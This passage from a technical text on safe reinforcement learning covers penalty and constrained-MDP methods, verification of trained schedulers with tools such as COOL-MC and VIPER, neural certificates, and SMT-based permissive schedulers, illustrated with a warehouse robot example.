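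These ties are common because constrained problems often need a randomised scheduler, which can be optimal for a weighted reward only if the actions it mixes have equal value. If the weighted problem has only one optimal scheduler at the best multipliers, that scheduler also solves the constrained problem.

Their remedy adds the multipliers to the state. During training, the program draws many combinations of position and multipliers and learns the best action for each, using any reinforcement-learning algorithm. In operation, the robot starts with both multipliers at 0, acts for a fixed number of steps, then raises the multiplier of any region where it has spent too little time and lowers the others. The multiplier serves as a memory of the shortfall. Once it is large enough, the robot stays in the neglected region until it has made up the time. Memory can replace randomness here, since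 a robot that repeats the sequence $R_0, R_1, R_1, R_0, R_2, R_2$ also spends a third of its time in each region.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that with this method the long-run shares of time meet the requirements with probability 1, and that the reward is at most $\eta B^2/2$ below the optimum, where $B$ is the most by which a single step can differ from its requirement. A larger step size $\eta$ corrects shortfalls faster but weakens the guarantee on reward. The proof assumes that some scheduler meets every requirement with room to spare, that each period gives an unbiased estimate of the scheduler's long-run behaviour, and that training has found the best action for every multiplier.

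In a larger test, a simulated robot on a 10-by-10 square had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it did so in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps. On the three-region task, the team also tried the ordinary approach, which keeps adjusting one policy while the multipliers change. In one plotted switch, the multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds of training, but the policy changed only at about 390,000 because it had to relearn what to do. The shortfall kept growing in the meantime.

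The guarantee suits patrol times better than collisions, because a robot can later make up for neglecting a region but not for a crash that ends the run. In the warehouse, a robot that starts with $c = 0$ takes the corridor until the multiplier passes 160. Its first trips carry a collision risk of 0.05, above the limit of 0.02, and the average meets the limit only after many trips.

### When a finite penalty is enough

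Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove that any penalty at or above some finite threshold makes every optimal controller both safe and optimal for the original task. This is compatible with the earlier result, which it seems to contradict, because Massiani and colleagues require zero risk, $\lambda = 0$. The best safe scheduler is then deterministic, so the penalty does not have to produce a tie.

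Their proof divides the states into those from which the robot can avoid failure for ever and those from which it no longer can. A robot sliding off a ledge has not crashed yet but belongs to the second group. Suppose that every such doomed state leads to failure within $T_f$ steps and that the robot earns at most $R$ per step on the way. Its total discounted reward from there is then at most

$$R\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} - c\,\gamma^{T_f}.$$

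Raising the penalty $c$ lowers the value of entering a doomed state as far as the designer likes and leaves the value of staying safe unchanged. Above some threshold, entering a doomed state is worse than the worst safe alternative, so no optimal controller does it.

The threshold contains the factor $1/\gamma^{T_f}$, which explains the increase from 160 to 437 in the warehouse. With $T_f = 100$, the factor is 2.7 at $\gamma = 0.99$ but about 38,000 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise designers to attach the penalty to the earliest state from which failure is certain instead of to the crash. Raising $\gamma$ shrinks the factor, but if staying safe brings a negative reward at every step, it also lowers the return from a long safe run, and the necessary penalty can go up again.

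The failure penalty needed also depends on the rest of the reward. In their simulated satellite, failure means crashing or drifting out of radio range. When the only reward was 1 for being at the target orbit, any penalty above 0 was enough. When the satellite earned 1 for being near the orbit at any speed, which also rewards passing through on the way to a crash, the penalty needed was 111. With a third reward, which subtracted reward for high speed and thrust, it was 136.

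These results assume deterministic movement. If movement is partly random, a dangerous action may cause harm so rarely that a given penalty does not outweigh the time saved by the action. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a paper on human supervision of AI agents, assumes that every unsafe policy violates the constraint with at least some fixed probability $m$. If the other costs are at most $K$ per step, a penalty above $K/((1-\gamma)m)$ guarantees safety. With $K = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $m = 0.001$, this threshold is 100,000. A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic schedulers, so such an $m$ exists for them, but the designer needs a model to find it.

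A guarantee for $\lambda > 0$ requires less knowledge. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, derive sufficient penalties from how much the objective can gain by ignoring safety. Applied to the warehouse, the argument takes two lines. The detour is safe and costs 10 minutes, so the best scheduler under penalty $c$ has a total cost of at most 10. At least 2 of those minutes are travel, so the expected penalty is at most 8, and

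$$\mathbb{P}(\lozenge T) \le \frac{8}{c}.$$

A penalty of 400 therefore keeps the collision probability within 0.02, however dangerous the corridor is. But at $c = 400$ the robot is so cautious that it always takes the detour, for 10 minutes instead of 6.8. The designer also has to know one safe scheduler and its cost, and the learner has to find the true optimum.

*Safe Value Functions* covers optimal controllers without the bonus for randomness that some methods add to encourage exploration. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) includes this bonus and shows that, when the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the policy's most probable action in each state matches the solution of the constrained problem. A robot that samples its actions from that policy can still pick a less probable, unsafe one. The paper extracts a safe policy from the learned one and finds that it can withstand stronger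 disturbances to its actions than those in training. Its analysis applies after learning has succeeded and does not cover accidents during training.

Although the theory allows arbitrarily large penalties, learning algorithms often can't handle them in practice. Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty can discourage exploration and make the numerical problem badly conditioned. Their proof also fails for neural networks, because an update for a state from which failure is unavoidable changes the values of safe states.

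More elaborate methods have mixed results. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) changes the policy in small steps and uses estimated future costs to keep each new policy within the limit. Jiang and colleagues report that methods of this type enforce the limit poorly when the estimates are far off, and that the Lagrangian method offers no theoretical or empirical guarantee. Earlier methods that put a stricter limit on every decision provide guarantees but can sacrifice a lot of reward. In a benchmark that Massiani and colleagues cite, penalty methods outperformed CPO on a standard set of simulated safety tasks, so a constrained method is not necessarily safer than a well-chosen penalty.

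### An expected total is not the probability of a violation

The constraint in a constrained MDP limits an average over runs. Take two robots that may each spend 25 minutes a day in an area reserved for people. The steady robot spends 20 minutes there every day. The erratic robot stays out on nine days out of ten and spends 200 minutes there on the tenth, so it also averages 20. Jiang and colleagues set out four kinds of constraint, which judge the two robots differently. With $D$ for the day's total and illustrative limits:

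| Constraint | Requirement | Steady robot | Erratic robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | $\mathbb{E}[D] \le 25$ | 20, met | 20, met |
| Chance constraint | $\mathbb{P}(D > 25) \le 0.05$ | 0, met | 0.1, broken |
| Expected excess | $\mathbb{E}[\max(D-25,\,0)] \le 5$ | 0, met | 17.5, broken |
| Worst case | $D \le 25$ in every run | met | broken |

Jiang and colleagues relate the third constraint to conditional value at risk, a measure from finance of how bad the bad outcomes are. Enforcing any constraint except the first requires tracking how much of its allowance the robot has used, so they add the running total to the state and penalise only runs that exceed the allowance.

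If the robot can collide more than once per run, a limit on the expected number of collisions is stricter than necessary, because the probability of at least one collision never exceeds the expected number and may be much lower. Discounting, by contrast, can make the limit too lenient. Suppose again that the corridor collision comes 100 steps after the choice and $\gamma = 0.99$. The expected discounted number of collisions is $0.05\cdot 0.366 = 0.018$, which satisfies a limit of 0.02, so a constrained learner would drive the corridor on every trip and collide on 5% of them. This cannot happen with a limit of $\lambda = 0$, because a discounted total is zero only if the robot never fails.

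A limit on the probability of failure also interferes with the way Q-learning works backwards from one state to the one before it. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe, 2023) restates an older counterexample. From the start, half of the runs go by chance into a region with a 0.2 risk of failure. The other half reach a state $j$, where the robot chooses between action A, which costs 20 and has a risk of 0.05, and action B, which costs 10 and has a risk of 0.1. The limit is 0.125. Measured from the start, A gives a total risk of $0.5\cdot 0.2 + 0.5\cdot 0.05 = 0.125$ and B gives 0.15, so only A is acceptable. Measured from $j$, B's risk of 0.1 is within the limit, so B looks optimal. The right choice at $j$ therefore depends on the risk in a region that the robot did not enter. A single penalty $c$ for the whole run avoids this error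 in this example, since any $c$ above 200 makes A better at $j$, but a method that compares each state's risk with the same limit does not.

A method that constrains expected cost may also never settle on one scheduler. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a deterministic learner that estimates each action's value and probability of failure. In each state, it takes the highest-value action whose estimated probability of failure is within a limit. In their example, the limit is 0.85, and going left ends the run sooner but is riskier than going right. While the current scheduler goes right, going left once and then right again has a failure probability of about 0.82, which is within the limit, so the learner switches to left. But always going left has a failure probability of about 0.89, so the learner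 switches back to right, and the cycle repeats. Lee and colleagues prevent this by permanently ruling out any action whose estimated risk has once exceeded the limit.

A reward for the robot's current state and action cannot depend on what happened earlier, so it cannot capture rules about sequences of events. For the low-battery rule, the designer can solve this by adding the automaton's mode to the state and penalizing the mode "broken".

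A discounted reward cannot reliably enforce the rule "visit the charger again and again for ever", because it favours early visits. Suppose one scheduler visits the charger on each of the first 100 steps and then never again, while another visits it on every tenth step for ever. With a reward of 1 per visit and $\gamma = 0.99$, the first earns about 63 and the second about 10, although only the second obeys the rule. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the first earns about 95 and the second about 100, but a longer first phase would reverse the order again, so no discount factor below 1 is right for every environment.

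### Safety during learning

The multiplier update raises $c$ only after the robot has exceeded the collision limit. If $c$ starts at 0, with $\eta = 1{,}000$ and periods of 100 trips, the warehouse robot must use the corridor for six periods on average before $c$ passes 160. The expected number of collisions in those 600 trips is 30, while the limit allows 12. A larger starting value would avoid this, but the designer would have to know roughly how large it must be, and exploration would still sometimes send the robot down the corridor.

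*AlwaysSafe* (2021) notes that most reinforcement-learning agents for constrained MDPs guarantee safety only after the learning phase. Its own algorithm needs a compact model of everything that affects safety, and the paper proves that the constraints hold throughout training if this model is correct. A compact model is possible when a few features of the state determine the danger, such as the two positions in the grid with the janitor. The algorithm starts with a conservative policy, computed from the safety model alone, and moves towards a greedier one as it learns about the rewards. In the paper's experiments, it stayed safe even when the reward encouraged dangerous behaviour. However, the constraints limit only the expected cost, so a single run can exceed the limit.

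### Reward-seeking and cautious agents compared

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, provide a direct measure of what a change of reward can achieve. To have something to test their shields on, they trained two agents for each of four models. A greedy agent pursued the original reward and ignored safety, and a timid one learned from a reward modified to favour safe choices. They also included an agent that acts at random. Without a shield, the agents reached a bad state with these probabilities:

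| Model | Greedy | Timid | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid with slippery cells and a pit | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.733 |
| Power management of a battery-run device | 0.479 | 0.063 | 0.131 |
| Drone delivery, 13-by-8 grid | 0.240 | 0.014 | 0.962 |
| Drone delivery, 21-by-15 grid | 0.912 | 0.016 | about 1 |

In the battery model, pursuing the reward was more dangerous than acting at random. The modified reward reduced the risk by a factor of nearly 8 in the battery model and by factors of about 17 and 57 in the drone models, but it made no difference in the slippery grid. Both timid drone agents would meet a limit of $\lambda = 0.05$, but none of the four would meet a limit of 0.01.

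All four models have a scheduler with zero risk, so the remaining danger was avoidable. The modification may have been too weak to outweigh the original reward, training may have stopped short of the optimum, or both. Heck and colleagues were not trying to find the best penalty, and a more careful designer might have done better. That designer would still have to compute each agent's probability of failure from a model to know whether the result was good enough.

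## Checking a scheduler after training

After training, the designer can compute a scheduler's probability of failure using the safety model, which describes the robot and its surroundings. The designer freezes the scheduler, builds its induced Markov chain from the model, and checks whether the probability of reaching $T$ is at most $\lambda$. The calculation is the same whether the scheduler came from Q-learning, another algorithm or a person.

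### Solving the chain

Suppose the warehouse corridor has a crossing halfway, and the trained scheduler always takes the corridor. Between the shelf and the crossing, the robot collides with probability 0.01. At the crossing, it gets through to the station with probability 0.75, has to back up to the shelf with probability 0.2, and collides with probability 0.05. The chain has four states. Writing $x$ for the probability of an eventual collision, $x$ is 1 at the collision and 0 at the station, and the other two values satisfy

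$$x_{\text{shelf}} = 0.99\,x_{\text{crossing}} + 0.01, \qquad x_{\text{crossing}} = 0.2\,x_{\text{shelf}} + 0.05.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $x_{\text{shelf}} = 0.0595 + 0.198\,x_{\text{shelf}}$, so $x_{\text{shelf}} = 0.0595/0.802 \approx 0.074$. The scheduler passes a check with $\lambda = 0.08$ and fails one with $\lambda = 0.05$. Adding up the risks of a single pass gives only 0.0595, because it leaves out the trips on which the robot backs up and tries again.

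Larger chains work the same way, with one equation per state. The program first sets $x = 0$ for every state that cannot reach $T$. Otherwise, a harmless state that the robot never leaves would give the equation $x = x$, which any number solves. The remaining equations are linear, without the maximum or minimum that a whole MDP requires, and have exactly one solution.

A fixed scheduler also makes the model smaller. The program needs only the states that the robot can reach under this scheduler and, for each one, only the transitions of the action the scheduler chooses.

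### Querying a neural network state by state

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that builds this chain when the scheduler is a neural network. The tool starts in the initial state, queries the network for an action, and looks up the possible next states and their probabilities in the model. It repeats this for every new state until none are left, and then Storm computes the result. Because the tool uses only the network's outputs, it works with any architecture, including deep Q-networks.

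In a second paper titled *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied the tool to a task scheduler that plans maintenance for three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition rating from 0 (failed) to 9. Every year the scheduler chooses no action, minor repairs, major repairs or replacement for each bridge, with up to 63 affordable combinations. Under the trained network, the probability of a bridge failing was 0.0355, which would meet a bound of $\lambda = 0.05$ but not one of 0.01.

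The table compares this model with a collision-avoidance benchmark from the 2022 paper, in which the tool computed the expected time until a collision.

| Model | MDP states | MDP transitions | Chain states | Chain transitions | Time to build and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bridges | 156,579 | 50.9 million | 27,856 | 227,468 | 51 seconds |
| Collision avoidance, 10-by-10 grid | 1.08 million | 118.6 million | 1.00 million | 29.3 million | 56 minutes |
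| Collision avoidance, 11-by-11 grid | 1.89 million | 212.0 million | 1.77 million | 52.4 million | 70 minutes |
| Collision avoidance, 12-by-12 grid | 3.15 million | 359.8 million | 2.99 million | 89.2 million | failed |

The savings from checking the chain instead of the full MDP vary widely between benchmarks. The bridge scheduler reaches fewer than a fifth of the MDP's states, and its chain has less than 1% of the transitions. In the collision benchmark, the robot can still reach more than 90% of the states, so nearly all of the saving comes from dropping the transitions of unused actions. This saving let Storm check the chain for the 10-by-10 grid, where it ran out of memory on the full MDP. Most of the time was spent building the chain rather than solving it.

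The bridge model was small enough for Storm to analyse in full, and Storm computed a minimum failure probability of 0. A designer who cared only about avoiding failure could have taken a zero-risk scheduler from the model checker. Checking a trained scheduler is more useful when the MDP is too large to solve, or when the costs are unknown and the robot has to learn them.

The same tool can show how much a scheduler depends on a sensor. Gross replaced the first bridge's exact rating with one of three coarse levels, left the network unchanged and rebuilt the chain. The failure probability barely changed, from 0.03547 to 0.03542, so a rough inspection of that bridge would be enough for this scheduler.

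The method requires discrete states and actions and a memoryless scheduler. Recurrent networks carry information from one step to the next in a list of real numbers, so the chain's states would have to include that list. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that methods that turn this memory into a finite automaton scale exponentially with the length of the list, so they work only for small networks.

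### Checking one decision at a time

Without a model of the surroundings, a designer can still check the network's individual decisions. For example, the designer can check that the network never chooses "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if the distance reading is slightly wrong. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this step-wise verification and describes it as the most mature kind of verification.

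A common technique computes bounds on the network's output for a whole range of inputs at once. Suppose the reading $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the score for "turn" exceeds the score for "forward" by

$$0.15 - \max(0,\,x-0.5) - \max(0,\,0.5-x).$$

Each maximum lies between 0 and 0.1. If the program treats them separately, it can establish only that the difference is at least $-0.05$, which doesn't rule out the robot driving forward. It then splits the range at 0.5. In each half, one maximum is 0, so the difference is at least 0.05 and the robot always turns. A real network contains many such terms, and in the worst case the number of splits grows exponentially with the number of terms.

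Marzari and colleagues point out that a network can pass a check at every step and still cause a collision through a series of small errors. Mitsch likewise argues in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that safety depends on how the network and its surroundings interact, not just on the network itself.

### Extracting a decision tree

Another approach replaces the network with a decision tree, which is easier to analyse. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball is left of the paddle, that ends in an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, an algorithm that trains a tree to imitate the network. VIPER records which actions the network takes and trains a tree on these records. It then lets the tree act, adds to the records the actions the network would choose in the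 states the tree visits, and trains a new tree. It repeats this process with each new tree.

VIPER also uses the network's Q-values to weight each state by the gap between the values of its best and worst actions. Training therefore prioritizes the states where a bad choice would lose the most reward. In the video game Pong, a tree with 769 nodes achieved a perfect score. An earlier algorithm without these weights needed 7,967 nodes.

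The team verified a tree for a simplified Pong, in which a ball bounces around a screen and a paddle must keep it off the bottom. The state consists of five real numbers, so there are infinitely many states and a program cannot check them one by one. But the tree and the ball's movement are both piecewise linear, so the team could write "the ball starts in the upper half and does not come back up within 40 steps" as a formula of linear inequalities. A solver then searched for values that make the formula true; if none exist, the paddle never misses.

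The tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in 50 test games, yet the solver found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The solver proved that no counterexample remained after the team either added one question at the top of the tree or made the paddle slightly longer. Each of these checks took less than 5 seconds.

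The result covers only the tree, so the robot must run the tree instead of the network. The original network did not make this mistake, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it made others.

Their other checks covered less. A three-node tree for balancing a pole on a cart passed its check in 1.5 seconds, but the check covered only the first ten steps and used a linear approximation of the physics. They had no model of the original Pong, so they checked only how far the inputs could change before the tree changed its action. This took under 3 seconds for each of five states. A verifier for neural networks took 12 to 649 seconds on four of these states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

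The method also depends on how easily a tree can imitate the network. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) observes that the extracted scheduler performs poorly when the tree approximates the network poorly. On a simulated running robot, VIPER produced a tree with 9,757 nodes that earned about 4% less reward than the network. Bastani and colleagues did not verify this tree.

### Training a certificate

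A third approach keeps the network and trains a proof alongside it. Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia (2025), in *Certificates in AI*, use the term "certifiable machine learning" for systems that produce a result together with a certificate that the result can be trusted. For a scheduler, the certificate is a function $V$ that assigns a nonnegative number to each state. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, require three things of it:

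- $V$ is at most 1 in every initial state.
- $V$ is at least $1/\lambda$ in every bad state.
- In every other state outside the goal where $V$ is below $1/\lambda$, the expected value of $V$ after the next step is lower than its current value by at least some fixed amount.

The value starts at 1 or less and does not rise on average. If the robot reached $T$ with a probability above $\lambda$, the average would exceed $\lambda\cdot 1/\lambda = 1$, which is impossible. The robot also cannot wander forever, because a nonnegative value cannot keep falling by a fixed amount. The certificate therefore proves that, with probability at least $1-\lambda$, the robot reaches the goal without entering $T$.

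For the warehouse chain and $\lambda = 0.08$, one certificate is $V = 1$ at the shelf, 0.85 at the crossing, 0 at the station and 12.5 at the collision. From the shelf, the expected next value is $0.99\cdot 0.85 + 0.01\cdot 12.5 \approx 0.97$, which is below 1. From the crossing, it is $0.2\cdot 1 + 0.05\cdot 12.5 = 0.825$, which is below 0.85. Checking these two inequalities proves the bound without solving any equations. No certificate exists for $\lambda = 0.07$, because the true collision probability is 0.074.

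Checking a certificate is much simpler than finding one, and Giacobbe (2025), in *Neural certificates*, bases the approach on this difference. A neural network can therefore propose $V$ without anyone having to trust its training. A separate program, the verifier, checks the three conditions and returns the states where they fail. The learner trains on those states and tries again. In the version by Badings and colleagues, the learner also adjusts the scheduler, so the scheduler that passes may differ from the one that reinforcement learning produced.

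The verifier cannot check infinitely many states one by one, so it divides the state space into cells and tests a stricter condition in each, with a margin for how much $V$ can change inside the cell. If $V$ is steep, the cells must be tiny to keep this margin small. When $\lambda$ is one in a million, $V$ must rise by 999,999 between the initial states and the bad ones. Badings and colleagues instead train the logarithm of $V$, which rises by only 13.8. Together with better estimates of steepness, this let them verify success probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

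The number of cells still limits how complex a robot can be verified. At 100 cells per dimension, a pendulum, whose state is an angle and a speed, needs 10,000 cells. An arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds, so it would need $10^{24}$. Verifiers can use small cells only where necessary, but in the worst case the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Marzari and colleagues conclude that learned certificates move the work of verification elsewhere rather than removing it. Control engineers use a related kind of certificate, the barrier function, to keep a moving robot inside a safe region.

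### How much testing would show the same

Testing needs no model and works for a network of any size. The designer runs the frozen scheduler for $n$ independent episodes and counts violations. If the violation probability were $\lambda$ or more, the probability of seeing none would be at most $(1-\lambda)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the violation probability is below $\lambda$, the designer therefore needs

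$$(1-\lambda)^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\lambda)} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

For $\lambda = 0.001$, this again gives 2,995 episodes, all without a violation. At 5 minutes per trip, the warehouse robot would need about ten days to complete them. For $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, it would need about 3 million episodes, or 28 years of nonstop driving. The 50 perfect games of simplified Pong show only that the tree's failure probability is below about 6%, so the later counterexample does not contradict them.

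A scheduler can also fail such a test even though it meets the bound. If its true violation probability is 0.0005, half the limit, it has about a 78% chance of at least one violation in 2,995 episodes. The designer cannot just repeat the test until the scheduler passes, because any scheduler that sometimes completes an episode without a violation will eventually complete 2,995 in a row. The designer can plan a test that allows one violation, but this has to be decided in advance, and the test needs about 4,740 episodes.

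With a model, computing a small probability takes no more work than computing a large one. In under a minute of computation, Gross found that the bridge scheduler runs out of money with a probability of about 1.2 in a million. Seeing this happen once in simulation would take about 850,000 twenty-year runs on average. A fast simulator can produce that many runs, but the result depends on the simulator just as verification depends on its model. Only tests on the real robot avoid this dependence, and they are informative only if the test conditions match those in which the robot will work.

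### After a failed check

When a chain fails, the designer can list paths to $T$ until their probabilities add up to more than $\lambda$. In the warehouse with $\lambda = 0.05$, two paths are enough. The robot collides before the crossing with probability 0.01 and on its first attempt at the crossing with probability 0.0495. Most of the risk is at the crossing, so the designer might make the robot wait there for traffic to clear. If waiting reduces the collision probability at the crossing from 0.05 to 0.02 and raises the probability of getting through by the same amount, $x_{\text{shelf}}$ falls to 0.037 and the scheduler passes.

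COOL-MC can test such changes without retraining. It replaces one action with another wherever the network chooses the first, rebuilds the chain and computes the new probability. The designer can also retrain with a higher penalty, but the new scheduler may fail in a different place, so it needs its own check.

A failed certificate is harder to interpret. The scheduler may be unsafe, the learner may have proposed a poor $V$, or the cells may be too large. If the loop between learner and verifier never finishes, the designer still doesn't know whether the scheduler is safe.

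### What a passed check does not cover

A passed check applies only to the scheduler that was checked. If the robot keeps learning, each update can change its actions and therefore the chain, so the old result no longer applies. Repeating the check after every update might be practical for the bridges, which take 51 seconds each, but not for the larger collision benchmark, which takes 70 minutes.

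The check also covers only runs that start from the model's initial states. Building only the part of the chain reachable from those states saves work, but it leaves out every other state. If someone carries the robot to another aisle and restarts it there, the result may not apply. The Kinova arm that ran past a joint limit had started from a posture outside its training, and a check that began only from the training posture would not have covered that run.

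Errors in the model carry over to the result. If the true collision probability at the warehouse crossing is 0.10 instead of 0.05, and fewer trips get through, the total risk is 0.136 instead of 0.074. A scheduler that passed at $\lambda = 0.08$ is then unsafe. Gross cautions that the bridge model uses artificial deterioration rates, so its absolute figures are a poor guide to real bridges. The model also assumes that every condition rating is correct, although inspectors can differ by several points on the same component. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) similarly warns that policies verified on its model may not transfer to real clinics.

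A check after training cannot prevent collisions during training. If the robot learns in the real warehouse, the designer has to either limit in advance what it may try or block unsafe actions as it drives.

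## Learning inside a verified set of schedulers

Junges and colleagues restrict in advance what the robot may try. As in the janitor example, the designer knows the transition probabilities but not the costs, and the method needs only a lower and an upper limit for the cost of each action. Whether a scheduler is safe depends only on the probabilities, so a program can work out which behaviour is safe before the robot moves. Q-learning then looks for the lowest-cost behaviour within the behaviour that this program allows.

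Junges and colleagues give the robot a whole set of safe schedulers at once. It would be simpler to try safe schedulers one at a time and keep the one with the lowest cost, but an MDP with two actions in each of 100 states has $2^{100}$ deterministic schedulers, far too many to try.

### Permissive schedulers

A permissive scheduler $\theta$ assigns to each state a nonempty set of actions that the robot may take there. An ordinary scheduler complies with $\theta$ if it always chooses from these sets. $\theta$ is safe for $\mathbb{P}_{\le\lambda}(\lozenge T)$ if every compliant scheduler reaches $T$ with probability at most $\lambda$. To check this, a program deletes the actions that $\theta$ does not allow from the MDP and computes the maximum probability of reaching $T$ in the MDP that remains. If this probability is at most $\lambda$, $\theta$ is safe.

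A robot that is still learning changes its choices as its estimates change and sometimes picks an action at random, so it does not follow one fixed scheduler. The bound still holds because some memoryless deterministic scheduler already attains the greatest probability of reaching $T$, a result restated in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024). Switching and mixing among the open actions therefore cannot raise the risk further. If the safety model is correct, the robot's probability of reaching $T$ is at most $\lambda$ on every run from the initial state, including its first.

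The bound still applies to each run separately, so a designer who wants no collisions during learning has to set $\lambda = 0$.

### Safe choices that conflict

Finding all the safe schedulers and leaving open every action that any of them uses does not guarantee safety, as Junges and colleagues show with a small example. The robot chooses $a$ or $b$ in state $s_0$. Action $a$ leads to $s_1$ with probability 0.6 and $b$ with probability 0.4; otherwise the run ends harmlessly. In $s_1$, the robot chooses $c$, which leads to the bad state $s_2$ with probability 0.6, or $d$, which leads there with probability 0.4. The limit on the probability of reaching $s_2$ is $\lambda = 0.3$.

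| Choice in $s_0$ | Choice in $s_1$ | Probability of reaching $s_2$ | Within 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $c$ | 0.36 | no |
| $a$ | $d$ | 0.24 | yes |
| $b$ | $c$ | 0.24 | yes |
| $b$ | $d$ | 0.16 | yes |

Three of the four deterministic schedulers are safe, and together they use all four actions. But if all four actions remain allowed, the robot can combine $a$ from one safe scheduler with $c$ from another, and it then reaches the bad state with probability 0.36.

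A safe permissive scheduler has to exclude either $a$ or $c$. If it excludes $c$, it still allows $a$ followed by $d$ and $b$ followed by $d$. If it excludes $a$, it still allows $b$ followed by $c$ or $d$. In both cases it loses one safe scheduler, which might be the one with the lowest cost.

A robot with memory could keep all three by allowing only $d$ after $a$, and both $c$ and $d$ after $b$. Junges and colleagues mention this possibility but, for practical reasons, use only memoryless schedulers. In 2026, Heck and colleagues developed a theory of rules that depend on the robot's history.

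### Why the full set is hard to describe

We can describe all the safe deterministic schedulers exactly by listing the combinations of actions that no safe scheduler can contain. In the example, the list has one entry, $a$ with $c$. Junges and colleagues prove that the list can grow exponentially with the number of states.

Their proof uses a chain of states that can be pictured as a row of $n$ gates, with the bad state behind the last one. At each gate, the robot can stop for a check, which ends the run harmlessly half the time and otherwise lets it through, or it can skip the check and drive on. If it skips $k$ checks, it reaches the bad state with probability $0.5^{\,n-k}$. With four gates and $\lambda = 0.125$, the robot can skip one check but not two, so each of the six pairs of skips is a separate conflict. For an even number of gates and $\lambda = 0.5^{\,n/2+1}$, every set of $n/2$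 skips is a minimal conflict, and there are

$$\binom{n}{n/2} \ge 2^{n/2}$$

of them. Twenty gates give 184,756 conflicts and forty give about 138 billion, although the MDP for forty gates has only 42 states.

The proof applies to lists of conflicts, and other descriptions may be shorter. For the gates, the single rule "skip fewer than $n/2$ checks" is equivalent to the whole list. A less regular model may have no such rule, and Junges and colleagues take their result as a strong indication that an exact description is not feasible. Their method instead computes one safe permissive scheduler at a time, each covering part of the full set.

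### The constraint encoding

To find a safe permissive scheduler, the program writes the requirements as a formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a tool that searches for values satisfying a mixture of logical and arithmetic conditions. The formula has two kinds of unknowns. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the variable $y_{s,a}$ is true if the action stays open. For each state, the number $p_s$ between 0 and 1 is an upper bound on the probability of reaching $T$ from there with any combination of open actions. There are four constraints:

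$$p_{s_I} \le \lambda \tag{1}$$

$$\bigvee_{a \in Act(s)} y_{s,a} \quad \text{for every state } s \tag{2}$$

$$p_s = 1 \quad \text{for every } s \in T \tag{3}$$

$$y_{s,a} \rightarrow p_s \ge \sum_{s'} P(s,a)(s')\, p_{s'} \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a \in Act(s) \tag{4}$$

where $Act(s)$ is the set of actions available in $s$. The first constraint keeps the risk from the initial state within the limit. The second leaves at least one action open in every state, and the third gives every bad state a risk of 1. The fourth makes the risk at a state at least as great as the risk that follows from each open action. It has no effect on closed actions.

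In the example with $s_0$ and $s_1$, the solver cannot leave every action open. Action $c$ requires $p_{s_1} \ge 0.6$, so action $a$ requires $p_{s_0} \ge 0.6\cdot 0.6 = 0.36$, which contradicts $p_{s_0} \le 0.3$. If the solver closes $c$, the values $p_{s_1} = 0.4$ and $p_{s_0} = 0.24$ satisfy all four constraints.

The constraints allow $p_s$ to be above the greatest probability of reaching $T$ from $s$, but not below it. The calculation that works backwards from $T$ starts with values of 1 in the bad states and 0 elsewhere, none of which exceeds $p_s$. If no value exceeds $p_s$ after one round, constraint 4 ensures that none does after the next. The greatest probability is the limit of these values, so it cannot exceed $p_s$ either, and constraint 1 keeps it within $\lambda$. Conversely, for any safe set of open actions, the true greatest probabilities satisfy all four constraints. The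 formula therefore describes exactly the safe deterministic permissive schedulers.

The formula does not require many open actions, so a solver could return a single scheduler. The prototype therefore keeps opening actions until opening any other would break a constraint. The resulting set is locally maximal, but a quite different set might have more open actions.

### The loop

The program starts by setting the cost of every action to its known lower limit. It then repeats these steps:

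1. The solver computes a safe permissive scheduler.
2. The robot runs Q-learning using only the open actions and records the actual costs of the actions it takes. This produces the cheapest scheduler in the set.
3. The program computes the lowest expected cost in the whole MDP, ignoring safety and using the lower limit for every action whose cost is still unknown. No safe scheduler can cost less than this, so it is a lower bound on the optimum. The cheapest safe scheduler found so far gives an upper bound.
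4. The program stops if that scheduler meets the performance specification or if the two bounds are equal. Otherwise, it excludes the scheduler and returns to the first step. It also stops when the solver finds no further permissive scheduler.

To exclude a scheduler $\sigma$, the program adds the constraint

$$\bigvee_{s \in S} \neg\, y_{s,\sigma(s)},$$

which makes the next permissive scheduler close at least one action that $\sigma$ uses. Junges and colleagues chose an SMT solver partly because they did not want each added constraint to restart the whole search.

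At the start of each learning phase, the program fills the Q-table with overly favourable estimates. Untried actions then look good, so the robot tries them early.

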